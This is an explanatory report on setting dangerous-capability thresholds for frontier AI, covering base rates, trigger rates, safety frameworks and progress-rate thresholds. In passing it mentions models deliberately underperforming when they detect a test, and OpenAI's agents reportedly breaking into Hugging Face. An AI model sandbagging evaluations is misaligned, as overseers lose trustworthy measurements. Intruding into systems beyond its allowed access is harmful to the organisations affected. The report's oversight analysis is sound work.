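# Setting dangerous-capability thresholds for AI from earlier models when base rates are unknown

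## What a capability threshold is and which base rate is missing

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which an artificial intelligence (AI) developer or a regulator requires added safeguards, tighter security or a halt. Such thresholds apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. Most concern a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or to speed up AI research. The developer tests a model and compares the result with the threshold to decide how much protection the model needs.

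The hard part of setting a capability threshold is deciding where to put it, because nobody knows how often models with a given test score enable serious harm. People who set thresholds therefore work from things they can observe: the scores of earlier models, the past rate of progress, the performance of human experts, or the number of alarms an organisation will tolerate. A reference point of this kind is an anchor. In an older example, criminal sentencing guidelines started from the average sentences that judges had imposed before the guidelines existed.

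### Who sets the line and what follows a crossing

Developers wrote the first thresholds themselves. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. Four more have joined since. By December 2025 twelve companies had published safety frameworks, and all but three of these (Naver's, Cohere's and NVIDIA's) contained capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities. Six signatories of the Seoul commitments, including Mistral AI, had published no framework when METR compiled its *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The frameworks also change quickly. The 2025 comparison covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and METR's *Published company policies* already lists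 version 3.4.

Legislators have so far mostly required developers to have thresholds and let them choose the level. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that the state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of the framework it wrote. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must define measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The EU's AI Act does set a numerical threshold, but for training computation rather than capability. It presumes systemic risk in models whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations.

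Crossing a threshold can trigger several responses from the developer. Eleven of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison commit the developer to protecting the model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run the model. All twelve include limits on deployment, nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. OpenAI's framework has two levels. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

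In September 2026 OpenAI placed a model, Astra, at the Critical level for cyberattacks for the first time. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says it believes that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Protection at this level takes considerable computing power. While Astra was still approaching that level, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%.

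### From a test score to expected harm

A hypothetical developer uses a test of 100 questions on laboratory troubleshooting to help decide whether a model needs a safeguard. It worries that a model could give novices meaningful help that lets them create a known biological threat, which is the ability described in OpenAI's High threshold for biology. The developer treats 70 correct answers as evidence of that ability, so 70 is the cut score. A new model gets 74.

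| Step | Claim | What supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Test result | The model answers 74 of 100 questions | Measurement, which depends on how hard the testers tried |
| Cut score | 74 is above the line | Arithmetic, once somebody has chosen 70 by judgement |
| Capability threshold | A model above the line can really help a novice through the work | Mostly judgement; trials with people can measure part of it |
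| Expected harm | Help of this kind would add more harm than society should accept | Judgement about attackers, access and defences |

A test understates a model's ability if testers put too little effort into elicitation, which means drawing out everything the model can do, for instance with better prompts, tools or extra training. An attacker could then get a higher score than the testers did. Only seven of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison include a commitment to full elicitation.

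Inferring capability from a score is even less reliable, because models with quite different abilities can get the same score of 74. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a model must find and exploit a software flaw. If the task was in the training data, the model may recall the solution. If the testers use a new flaw and leave the model connected to the internet, it may look up a description of the flaw. If they cut the connection, the test no longer resembles a real attack.

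An uplift trial is one way to measure the step more directly. Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task, or at a safe stand-in for it, with a model than without one. Marginal risk is a related term for the risk a model adds relative to a chosen baseline, such as the tools people already have.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

The last row of the table would be easier to fill if somebody had said how much harm is too much. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls such a limit, set on the likelihood and severity of harm itself, a risk threshold. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. UK nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable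 below one in a million.

A developer can derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold by setting the limit on risk, modelling the routes from the AI system to the harm, and looking for the level of capability at which the estimated risk would exceed that limit. (The formulas are in the later section on estimated harm.) Using the same unit throughout, such as deaths or dollars, lets the developer hold cyberattacks and biological weapons to the same standard. If it writes a separate threshold for each, it may accept far more risk in one field than in the other without anybody noticing.

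The objection to risk thresholds is that estimates of AI risk are poor. Aviation regulators can estimate risk from operating data and well-understood ways in which parts fail. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, lists the lack of historical data among the main obstacles to doing the same for AI. A company that must stay below a risk threshold also has a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues accept both points. As a compromise, they recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions on the capability thresholds.

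That seems right, but it makes the capability threshold only as reliable as the estimate behind it. Koessler and colleagues also observed that companies mostly ask whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and neglect how likely that harm is. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it is unclear what probability of such harm the company would accept.

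### Two unknown rates

People who say that "the base rate is unknown" may mean either of two things, and the difference matters for everything that follows.

Suppose that evaluators give the 100-question test to 40 models and 12 of them reach the cut score of 70. The trigger rate, the share of assessed models that a threshold flags, is 12 in 40, or 30%. Suppose also that somebody finds out by independent means that 3 of the 12 flagged models and 1 of the other 28 have the dangerous capability. The base rate is the share of models in a defined group that truly have the capability. It is 3 in 12, or 25%, among the flagged models and 4 in 40, or 10%, among all the models tested. The nine flagged models without the capability are false alarms, and the one unflagged model with it is a miss.

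The evaluators can calculate the trigger rate directly from the scores. They lack a verified base rate, meaning one based on evidence other than the test they are trying to set, and everything after "now suppose" depends on it. The decisive experiment would be a real attack, so researchers have to use harmless substitutes. There are also few frontier models, and each new generation differs from the last, so a rate that held for last year's group may not hold for this year's. The arithmetic of alarms, covered in its own section below, depends heavily on the base rate.

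The other unknown is the harm frequency, which is how often a given harm occurs over a stated period. It can change independently of the base rate. All 12 flagged models might be able to help a novice build a weapon while no attack occurs, because nobody with the intent has access to them. Or none of them might have the ability while attackers use conventional tools. A decade without attacks is therefore weak evidence that models lack a capability, and a series of attacks does not show which model, if any, made them possible.

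### Why cyberattacks leave a record

The two main fields of misuse differ sharply in how much anyone can learn about how often harm occurs. Cyberattacks are common, and many leave traces such as server logs, ransom demands, insurance claims and notices to customers. Most do limited damage, and the victims can still report them afterwards. AI systems already appear in this record. In July 2026 OpenAI's own agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company restructured its internal research systems afterwards.

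Sophisticated biological attacks are rare, and the people who prepare them have good reason to hide their work. An attempt that fails in the laboratory may never be discovered. The few known cases also differ so much in method and purpose that an average over them means little. Other dangerous industries learned from many accidents, but Stelling and colleagues note that irreversible or global harms would remove that feedback.

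Suppose, to use invented figures, that a country records 400 attacks of one kind in a typical year. Chance alone moves the count by about 20 (the square root of 400), so a jump to 500 would stand out within a year. Now suppose that large biological attacks occur once a century on average and that AI doubles the rate. If attacks are independent, the chance of a decade without any falls from about 90% to about 82%, so ten years without an attack would barely help us tell whether the rate had doubled.

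The cyber record is also incomplete, because some victims don't report attacks and investigators can seldom tell from logs whether the intruder used a model. A bigger problem is that the record consists of ordinary attacks, while OpenAI reserves its Critical level for new kinds of threat with "no ready precedent". So despite the many recorded incidents, estimating a base rate for the most severe cyberattacks looks more like the problem in biology, where there are few past cases.

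### Lines relative to other models and lines fixed by ability

School exams can be graded by a relative or an absolute standard. A teacher who gives an A to the best three of thirty pupils is using a relative standard. Three pupils get an A however well the class does, and each pupil's grade depends on the others. If the teacher instead gives an A to every pupil who scores at least 80 marks, the standard is absolute, and anywhere from none to all thirty may get one. But 80 marks on an easy paper is little evidence of ability, so somebody still has to establish what a pupil with that score can do.

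AI thresholds can also be relative or absolute. "More capable than any model released so far" is a relative threshold, and so is "a few points above last year's best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)". The ECI gives each model a single score, which the research organisation Epoch AI estimates by combining results on many benchmarks. "Able to take a novice through the production of a known pathogen" is an absolute threshold.

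Several thresholds are defined relative to a fixed year, so they do not shift over time. OpenAI's High level for biology is based on how much a model helps compared with the tools available in 2021. One of OpenAI's thresholds for AI self-improvement is a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

Thresholds that depend on competitors' models can loosen over time. The versions of the OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined let the company judge its safeguards by marginal risk if another developer has already released a comparable model with weaker safeguards. This is sound for a single release, since a second copy of a danger adds less risk than the first, but the increases can add up over many releases. For example, if developers accept any model that raises the yearly chance of a disaster by no more than 2 percentage points over what is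 already on the market, five releases in a row could each pass and together raise it by 10 points.

The newest proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), suggests that all developers share capability thresholds based on perplexity and other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and a lower value means better prediction. OpenAI does not specify a threshold value. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that values are hard to compare between laboratories, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report that draws on TechCrunch. Outsiders also cannot verify the figures OpenAI has released. A perplexity threshold would stay fixed, like the 80 marks, but it would describe text prediction. To say what danger begins at that value,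 someone would have to examine what models near it had proved able to do.

### How well developers justify their thresholds

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or below on quantitative thresholds, because they used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining what counts as meaningful. In these frameworks, no company stated its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity, and none showed in advance that its thresholds and safeguards together would keep risk below its tolerance.

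The benchmark is deliberately ambitious, and it scores what companies wrote, which may be better or worse than what they do. A framework could also earn marks for a clear threshold set at a useless level. But the written justification is what matters for the question of missing base rates, and companies give little of it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading companies had published and updated fuller frameworks, but that these still sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

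Experts have not agreed on a remedy. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On average, the experts wanted thresholds that outsiders can verify (1.56), expected conflicts of interest in setting them (1.54), and opposed letting companies set them alone (−1.43). They gave weaker support to specific methods of setting a capability threshold: threat models, which are accounts of how a capability could lead to harm (1.05), uplift studies (0.61), and derivation from risk thresholds (0.54). Private-sector respondents were roughly neutral on that last method (−0.08), while the others leaned towards it (0.70).

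The survey largely assumed that thresholds are useful, as its authors acknowledge. It also presented existing models as a basis only for training-compute thresholds, so it doesn't show whether experts support using earlier models to set capability thresholds.

### The choices in order

Gekker and colleagues recommend starting from the decision and working towards the number. In their example an official must decide whether to allow the deployment of a model and worries about software developers who work at power plants or similar sites. Such people already know the network, so skill at scouting it from outside hardly matters. What matters is help in moving from one machine to the next, and the line falls where the model can write code that does this without standard security software noticing. With the later steps added, a threshold-setter faces these choices:

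1. Which decision the threshold will govern, such as further training, internal use or public release.
2. Which threat model to guard against, including who the attackers are and what they can already do.
3. Which capability makes the critical difference to those attackers, for example by removing a bottleneck or letting them work at a larger scale.
4. What level of that capability is too much, and which anchor supports the choice. Gekker and colleagues ask for a level that testers can measure, that has a clear link to the threat, and that experts can agree a model has or has not reached.
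5. Which test to use, and how much effort to put into elicitation.
6. Where to put the cut score, given that a lower one produces more false alarms and a higher one more misses.
7. Which safeguards or halts follow a crossing, and who has the authority to order them.
8. What evidence would justify moving the line later, and who may move it.

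## Placing the line by the scores of earlier models

Earlier models are the easiest reference point to find, because developers and outside testers have already published many of their scores. A developer sets its threshold at or below the scores of some group of earlier models and examines any new model that reaches it more closely. The developer can do this without knowing how often models with a given score are dangerous, but it has to believe that the earlier models were safe enough to serve as a reference, and the evidence for that is weaker than it seems.

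### From a list of scores to a cut score

Take the 100-question test on laboratory troubleshooting again, with invented scores. The developer goes through five steps.

1. It chooses the reference models, here nine that the public can already use. They scored 38, 44, 47, 52, 55, 58, 61, 64 and 68. The developer should fix its rule for including models before it sees their scores, since dropping one strong model can move the line by several points.
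2. It fixes the test conditions. Each model gets the same questions, tools, number of attempts and elicitation effort. If an older model's published score comes from a weaker set-up, the developer runs the test again.
3. It chooses a statistic. The maximum is 68 and the median is 55. The second-highest score, 64, depends less on a single unusual model than the maximum does.
4. It subtracts a safety margin.
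5. It writes down the reason for each choice, so that somebody else can later check whether the reason still holds.

The safety margin in this example covers luck and weak elicitation. If a model would average 68 over many tests of this kind, its scores have a standard deviation of about 4.7 points, so it scores below 60 less than one time in twenty. The developer therefore subtracts 8 points for luck, and then another 4 for weak elicitation.

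The cut score is then 56, and four of the nine reference models score above it, so the test would have flagged them. If the developer regards those four as safe, it can either accept that many false alarms or shrink the margin, which increases the risk of passing a model as capable as the best of the nine.

Some definitions use time to measure how far a model is behind the best one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside audits for companies that build frontier systems, which it defines as general-purpose systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. This puts the line at roughly last year's best performance.

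### METR's template for developers behind the frontier

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is an example draft of a policy that sets thresholds using the scores of earlier models. METR wrote it for companies whose models are well behind the leading ones, so it starts with cheap public benchmarks. A company that adopts the draft considers the catastrophic risk from developing and releasing its model acceptable as long as the model scores below one set of thresholds on general benchmarks, scores below another set on benchmarks for dangerous fields, and has had no special training on chemical or biological data. If any of these conditions fails, the company must start fuller testing and match its safeguards to the results.

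For the dangerous fields METR lists these reference scores:

| Field | Test | Human experts | Earlier models | Cut score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | ProtocolQA (questions on laboratory protocols) | 79% | o1-preview 73.1%, GPT-4o 57.4% | blank |
| Chemical and biological weapons | BioLP-Bench (finding errors in protocols) | 38.4% | o1 33%, GPT-4o 20% | blank |
| Cyberattacks | eyeballvul (finding security flaws in code) | none listed | Claude 3 Opus 14.1%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 13.1% | blank |
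| AI research | LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | none listed | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 48.8% | blank |

METR leaves the last column for the developer to fill in and asks only that the lines be "significantly below" the scores of the experts and the reference models. On ProtocolQA, a line 10 points below the best model's score would be 63.1%, and GPT-4o itself would pass by scoring below it. A line 10 points below the weaker model's score would be 47.4%. A new model that scores 55% would pass with the first line but not the second.

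METR describes the general reference point as the frontier of early 2024, but its lists include the o1 models, which OpenAI released in the second half of that year. A developer that wants to keep to the stated date should drop the o1 models, and this slightly favours the lower line.

The test conditions also vary within the table. Both ProtocolQA model scores come from asking the model each question 32 times and taking its most common answer, while the BioLP-Bench scores come from a single attempt. A developer that asks its own model each ProtocolQA question only once would probably make it look further behind GPT-4o than it is. The o1 scores come from versions with safety measures in place. If those versions refused some questions, the scores understate the models' capabilities.

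A model has to stay below the line on every benchmark, so extra benchmarks make an alarm more likely. Suppose each of the four tests in the table has a 5% chance of flagging a given model. If the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would flag it would be 1 − 0.95<sup>4</sup>, or about 19%. If they all measured the same thing, the chance would stay at 5%. Real benchmarks overlap only partly, so the true figure is somewhere in between.

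### Testing again after a fourfold gain

Full testing takes weeks, and a developer won't want to repeat it after every small improvement. It can instead compare each new model with the last one that was fully tested, and repeat the testing only when the new model is clearly ahead. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a comprehensive assessment of any model "notably more capable" than the last one assessed that way. A model met this standard if its effective compute had grown by a factor of four or more, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. A company official could also choose to order an assessment, but otherwise the model needed no further testing.

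Effective compute measures the combined effect of larger training runs and better algorithms. Suppose the last assessed model scored 58 on the laboratory test, and models built the same way gain 5 points each time the developer doubles their training computation. If a new model scores 68, its 10-point gain equals two doublings, so its effective compute is four times the last model's, even if the gain came from better algorithms on the same chips. Anthropic called this measure an open research question and said the company might replace it.

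The rule compares each new model with the last *assessed* model, so increases in compute accumulate across releases. Suppose each release has three times the effective compute of the one before. The first release after an assessment has 3 times the assessed model's effective compute and needs no testing. The second has 9 times as much and does need testing. If the rule compared each model with its immediate predecessor, the increase would always be threefold and the compute test would never trigger an assessment.

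A fourfold rule also leaves a gap that the safety margin has to cover. In the example, a model can gain almost 10 points before anyone has to assess it. If the last assessed model scored 63 and the cut score is 70, the next model could score 72 and go untested until the six months are up. Anthropic's earlier testing method covered this gap with a sixfold buffer between current models and the capability threshold. In the example, the buffer is about 13 points, so any model above 57 would already be too close to the cut score.

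Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the precise buffer with confidence. In the same revision, Anthropic extended the time limit from three months to six because the shorter limit led teams to prioritise frequent tests over thorough ones.

Anthropic has since removed the fourfold rule from its policy as well. Under version 3.4, in force since July 2026, Anthropic publishes a separate risk analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. It also publishes a general risk report every three to six months. METR's template still has both the fourfold rule and the six-month limit. The newer wording suits a quantity that nobody can measure well, but it gives outsiders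 no figure to check, whereas under the old rule they could at least ask what the factor was.

### "High-impact capabilities" in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models", according to the European Commission's *Article 3*, which reproduces the Act's definitions. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to these capabilities and has a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

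The Act uses a relative threshold and considers harm afterwards. On a literal reading, at least one model always has high-impact capabilities, because the most advanced model matches itself. A model could also lose the status when more advanced models appear. The definition doesn't specify how to compare a model that leads in programming with one that leads in biology. In practice, the Act relies on its presumption about training computation, and the Commission can also designate a model by decision.

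Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose a way to turn the definition into a number. Their external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre proposes combining scores on existing benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH-level-5 and HumanEval, which cover general knowledge, advanced science, mathematics and programming. They would weight the scores using principal components analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of scores along which models differ most, and base the threshold on a reference model.

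A general score of this kind can show that a model is near the frontier, but a specialised danger needs its own test. In a simplified version with invented weights, the four benchmarks count for 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%. A reference model that scores 70, 50, 60 and 80 on them has a combined score of 64. A new model that scores 62, 58, 55 and 78 has a combined score of 62.6. It stays below the line even though it beats the reference model by 8 points on the second benchmark, advanced science, which is the most relevant to biological weapons.

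Hobbhahn and colleagues use statistics to compare two models but leave the choice of reference model to the enforcement authority, which should weigh law, policy and risk. They recommend revisiting the method every six months and want safeguards against companies that deliberately underperform on the benchmarks. A company has a reason to do this if it knows that scoring a point lower would free it from obligations.

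### How often a new model beats every earlier one

The simplest rule based on earlier models flags any new model that outscores all of them. Suppose the new model and the N earlier ones are interchangeable draws from the same pool, with no tied scores. Each of the N + 1 models is then equally likely to score highest, so the rule flags the new one with probability 1/(N + 1). With 19 earlier models, that is 1/20, or 5%.

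The same reasoning covers other statistics. A new model beats the second-highest of N earlier scores with probability 2/(N + 1), and the k-th highest with probability k/(N + 1). For the nine models in the laboratory example, the rates are:

| Cut score | Place among the nine earlier scores | Trigger rate if models are interchangeable |
|---|---|---|
| 68 | Highest | 10% |
| 64 | Second-highest | 20% |
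| 55 | Median | 50% |
| 56, after the safety margin | Between the fourth- and fifth-highest | Between 40% and 50% |

A line placed at any of the nine scores has a trigger rate of at least 10%. A developer that wants a 1% trigger rate from a line at the highest score needs 99 reference models, but far fewer comparable frontier models exist.

Some computer security systems have a false alarm rate that nobody chose. In *Where the Numbers Come From*, Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026) examined systems that learn what normal activity on a computer looks like and raise an alarm about anything unusual. Some of these systems use the highest score from a period of normal activity as their cut score. Moon and colleagues point out that the number of observations in that period, N, then fixes the false alarm rate at 1/(N + 1). When they set one system's cut score using only part of the normal period, with the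 same trained detector and test data, the median number of false alarms rose from 2 to 464.

Successive AI models are not interchangeable, because developers try to make each one better than the last. Suppose that scores rise by the same amount with every release and scatter randomly around that trend. If the scatter follows a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer upper tail), the chance that a new model beats all N earlier ones has an exact formula:

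(1 − e<sup>−g</sup>) / (1 − e<sup>−(N + 1)g</sup>)

Here g is the average gain per release multiplied by 1.28 and divided by the standard deviation of the scatter. As g approaches zero, the result approaches 1/(N + 1). For 19 earlier models it gives:

| Average gain per release, in standard deviations | Chance of beating all 19 earlier models |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.25 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 47% |
| 1 | 72% |
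| 2 | 92% |

Under steady progress, the rule flags most new frontier models, and under fast progress it flags nearly all of them. The number of reference models hardly affects the rate any more. With a gain of one standard deviation per release, the rate is 72% whether there are 19 earlier models or 99. The developer then learns little from an alarm beyond the fact that the model is new.

An analyst can check which case applies by listing models in order of release and counting the records, which are the models that score higher than all their predecessors. If 20 models were interchangeable, the expected number of records, including the first model, would be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20, or about 3.6. The Epoch Capabilities Index suits this count because it scores every model on one scale. The analyst still has to decide which models to list. If the list includes the small, cheap models that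 companies sell beside their flagships, most entries will not be records even when the frontier is moving quickly.

The reference scores in METR's template show the effect on a small scale. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 scored 85.7%, 88.3% and 91.8%, in order of release, so each later model set a record. On SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions, GPT-4o scored 39.0%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 28.9%, o1-mini 7.6% and o1 42.6%. Only o1 beat its predecessors, and o1-mini, which scored lowest, is a small model. Six of the template's lists include more than one model. Of the nine scores that follow the first on each list, five are records, compared with about 3.9 expected if the models were interchangeable.

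That difference is far too small to prove anything, and METR picked the models as examples. Still, o1 or o1-preview ranks first on all four lists that include either. A developer that used these lists and flagged any model that beat every earlier one would have flagged OpenAI's new flagship each time.

### Twenty releases without a catastrophe

The main argument for using earlier models is that companies released them and no catastrophe followed, so a new model that scores no higher should be safe too. This argument has some merit. If each such release had a one-in-three chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of 20 releases without one would be about 3 in 10,000.

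But 20 releases without a catastrophe can't rule out much lower rates that would still be intolerable. Let p be the probability that releasing a comparable model leads to a catastrophe. If releases are independent, the chance of no catastrophe in n releases is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>, or about 14% for 20 releases. The actual rate may be close to zero, but the record is also consistent with rates up to about one catastrophe in seven releases.

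| Releases without a catastrophe | 95% upper bound on the rate per release |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 40 | 7% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same mathematics to tests in which people try to make a model produce harmful answers, and traces it to a 1983 result by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. There too, it takes 299 trials without a harmful answer to reach an upper bound of 1%. Tests often use that many prompts, so Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks can give good evidence about common kinds of harm, but they are orders of magnitude too small for rare kinds. Thresholds set from earlier models also concern rare harms, and there are far fewer frontier model releases than test prompts.

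Kaur's way of weighing a clean result also works for releases. Suppose someone thinks the rate of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1% per release. The probability of twenty releases without a catastrophe is about 82% at the first rate and 98% at the second. After seeing twenty such releases, the person should lower the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to about 45%, so the releases do little to distinguish between two rates that differ tenfold.

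Even the 14% figure rests on the assumption that each release was a fair and independent trial of what the model could do, and releases fall short of that for several reasons.

Released models usually have safeguards. Companies train them to refuse dangerous requests, filter their answers and watch for misuse. A clean record therefore reflects both the model and its safeguards. Suppose the safeguards stop 90% of catastrophes. Then even if every one of the 20 models would have led to a catastrophe without them, the chance of a clean record would be 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12%. That is above the usual 5% cutoff, so a clean record can't rule out even this case. So a developer can't cite models released with safeguards as proof that a similar model doesn't need them.

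There may also have been few attempts. If competent attackers seriously tried to misuse only 2 of the 20 models, the record contains two trials, and the upper bound is 78%.

An attacker who gets useful advice may also need a year or more to obtain materials and practise before causing harm. If half of the 20 models came out too recently for an attack to have followed, only 10 releases count, and the bound rises to 26%.

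A model can also contribute to harm without anyone discovering the link. If investigators would discover it only half the time, the bound doubles to about 28%.

Finally, several releases from one company may share training data, methods and weaknesses, so each additional safe outcome among them adds little evidence. If the 20 models fall into five families, and all members of a family would turn out the same way, there are effectively five trials and the bound is 45%.

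The figures in these corrections are invented, and a developer will rarely know the right ones. The corrections also compound, because the same record can have both weak exposure and slow discovery. The record is better evidence in cybersecurity than in biology, but mainly about moderate harm.

### A known reference as an early warning

A developer can answer much of this by claiming only that the earlier models' scores mark the limit of people's experience. Testers have examined those models, the public has used them, and people have tried to break their safeguards, so something is known about models with such scores. Nobody has that experience with a model that scores well above them. A line at that limit is a reasonable place to start examining models more closely, even if the models below it were never proved safe.

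METR separates this use from the stronger one by asking developers to publish two kinds of score. An early warning threshold is a score below which the developer is confident that a model lacks the dangerous capability. A hazardous capability indicator is the developer's best estimate of how a model with that capability would score. In the laboratory example these might be 56 and 70. A model that scores 50 needs no further tests, and one that scores 62 needs fuller ones. A model that scores 74 needs safeguards unless the fuller tests give strong reason to think that it lacks the capability. Earlier scores can support the 56 but not the 70, since none of the nine models reached 70.

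The early warning works only if the developer can respond to it often, because steady progress will set it off with almost every flagship model. It is feasible to run more tests each time, but not to halt development. The reference models also need proper evaluations. METR lets a developer argue that a model lacks a capability because it is no more capable overall than another model, but only if testers have already evaluated that other model and reported the results.

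The new model must also be of the same kind as the old ones. A model trained on biological sequences might do badly on general questions and still be dangerous, which is presumably why METR's cheap tests don't apply to it. The score must also reflect what the model can do. Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform when they detect a test, and a model that did so could stay below any line based on the scores of earlier models that didn't.

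## Placing the line by the past rate of progress

When models improve steadily, almost every new flagship beats all earlier ones, so a record score is a poor warning sign. A developer can instead track the rate of improvement and treat a sharp rise in that rate as the warning. Developers use thresholds of this kind for automated AI research. They are concerned about a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research, which produces better systems that speed it up further.

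An analyst can break a biological attack into stages and estimate the chance of success at each. Automated research has no such sequence of stages leading to harm, and nothing like it has happened before. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) therefore consider it infeasible for now to model the harm, and base the threshold on the speed of progress instead. They expect faster progress to worsen other dangers too, because defences may not keep up with new models and researchers may understand those models less well.

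Direct tests of research ability are also becoming less useful. Anthropic used to give each model a set of research tasks and treat failure as evidence that the model could not speed up research much. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to a limited group of partners in April 2026, beat the top human marks on all of them, as had the models just before it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model concedes that the tasks no longer help to rule out a large speed-up.

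Setting a speed threshold requires only a history of scores, not a base rate. The weak point is the choice of multiple, because nobody has shown that danger begins at twice the past rate of progress rather than three times.

### Twice, five times or "substantially" faster

| Developer and version | How much faster | Compared with | For how long | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Five times | Equivalent progress in 2024 | "Several months" | The model causes the speed-up |
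| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Twice | Both the rate it would expect without significant AI help and the fastest extended rate it has seen without such help | Two years' progress in one | Plausibly responsible for much of the speed-up |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | "Substantially" | Historical rates | Not stated | The developer has used the model to accelerate AI development |

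OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets the Critical level for AI self-improvement at five times the past rate of progress, such as going from its model o1 to its successor o3 in four weeks. OpenAI was still applying the framework in August 2026. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced Google DeepMind's version, and the company updated the announcement in April 2026. Anterola and colleagues still quoted the September wording in July.

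Because progress compounds, doubling its rate squares the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, computation and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Two years of progress in one would make it grow 81-fold. By the same calculation, three months at five times the normal rate would bring 15 months of normal progress, or about a 16-fold gain, compared with 1.7-fold in a normal quarter.

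The twofold and fivefold lines can represent the same amount of extra progress. Two years of progress in one year puts a company 12 months ahead of its trend, and so does 15 months of progress in three months. Anterola and colleagues note this and propose the fivefold speed, kept up for at least three months, as a minimum for all companies. Reaching that speed takes a more advanced model, so they expect every company to be able to accept this minimum. The two lines differ for slower, longer accelerations. A company that progressed at twice its old speed for four years would be four years ahead of its trend without reaching the fivefold line.

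*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online critique, argues that OpenAI's threshold is reached only after about three years' worth of effective progress at the 2024 rate, which would take roughly seven months at five times that speed. It also objects that OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement or "several months", and that the GPT-5.5 system card lists outside evaluators for every tracked category except self-improvement.

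The critique's alternative is a halt when a model's time horizon, as measured by an independent body, passes two months. METR defines the time horizon as how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. This would give everyone a fixed line, but Anterola and colleagues found the measure close to its ceiling in May 2026, because frontier models now fail few of METR's tasks.

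In February 2026, Anthropic's policy referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant the rate of progress in AI capabilities, and it replaced the 2018–2024 baseline with the rate it would expect without significant AI help. In July, it added the comparison with the fastest rate sustained for at least three model generations.

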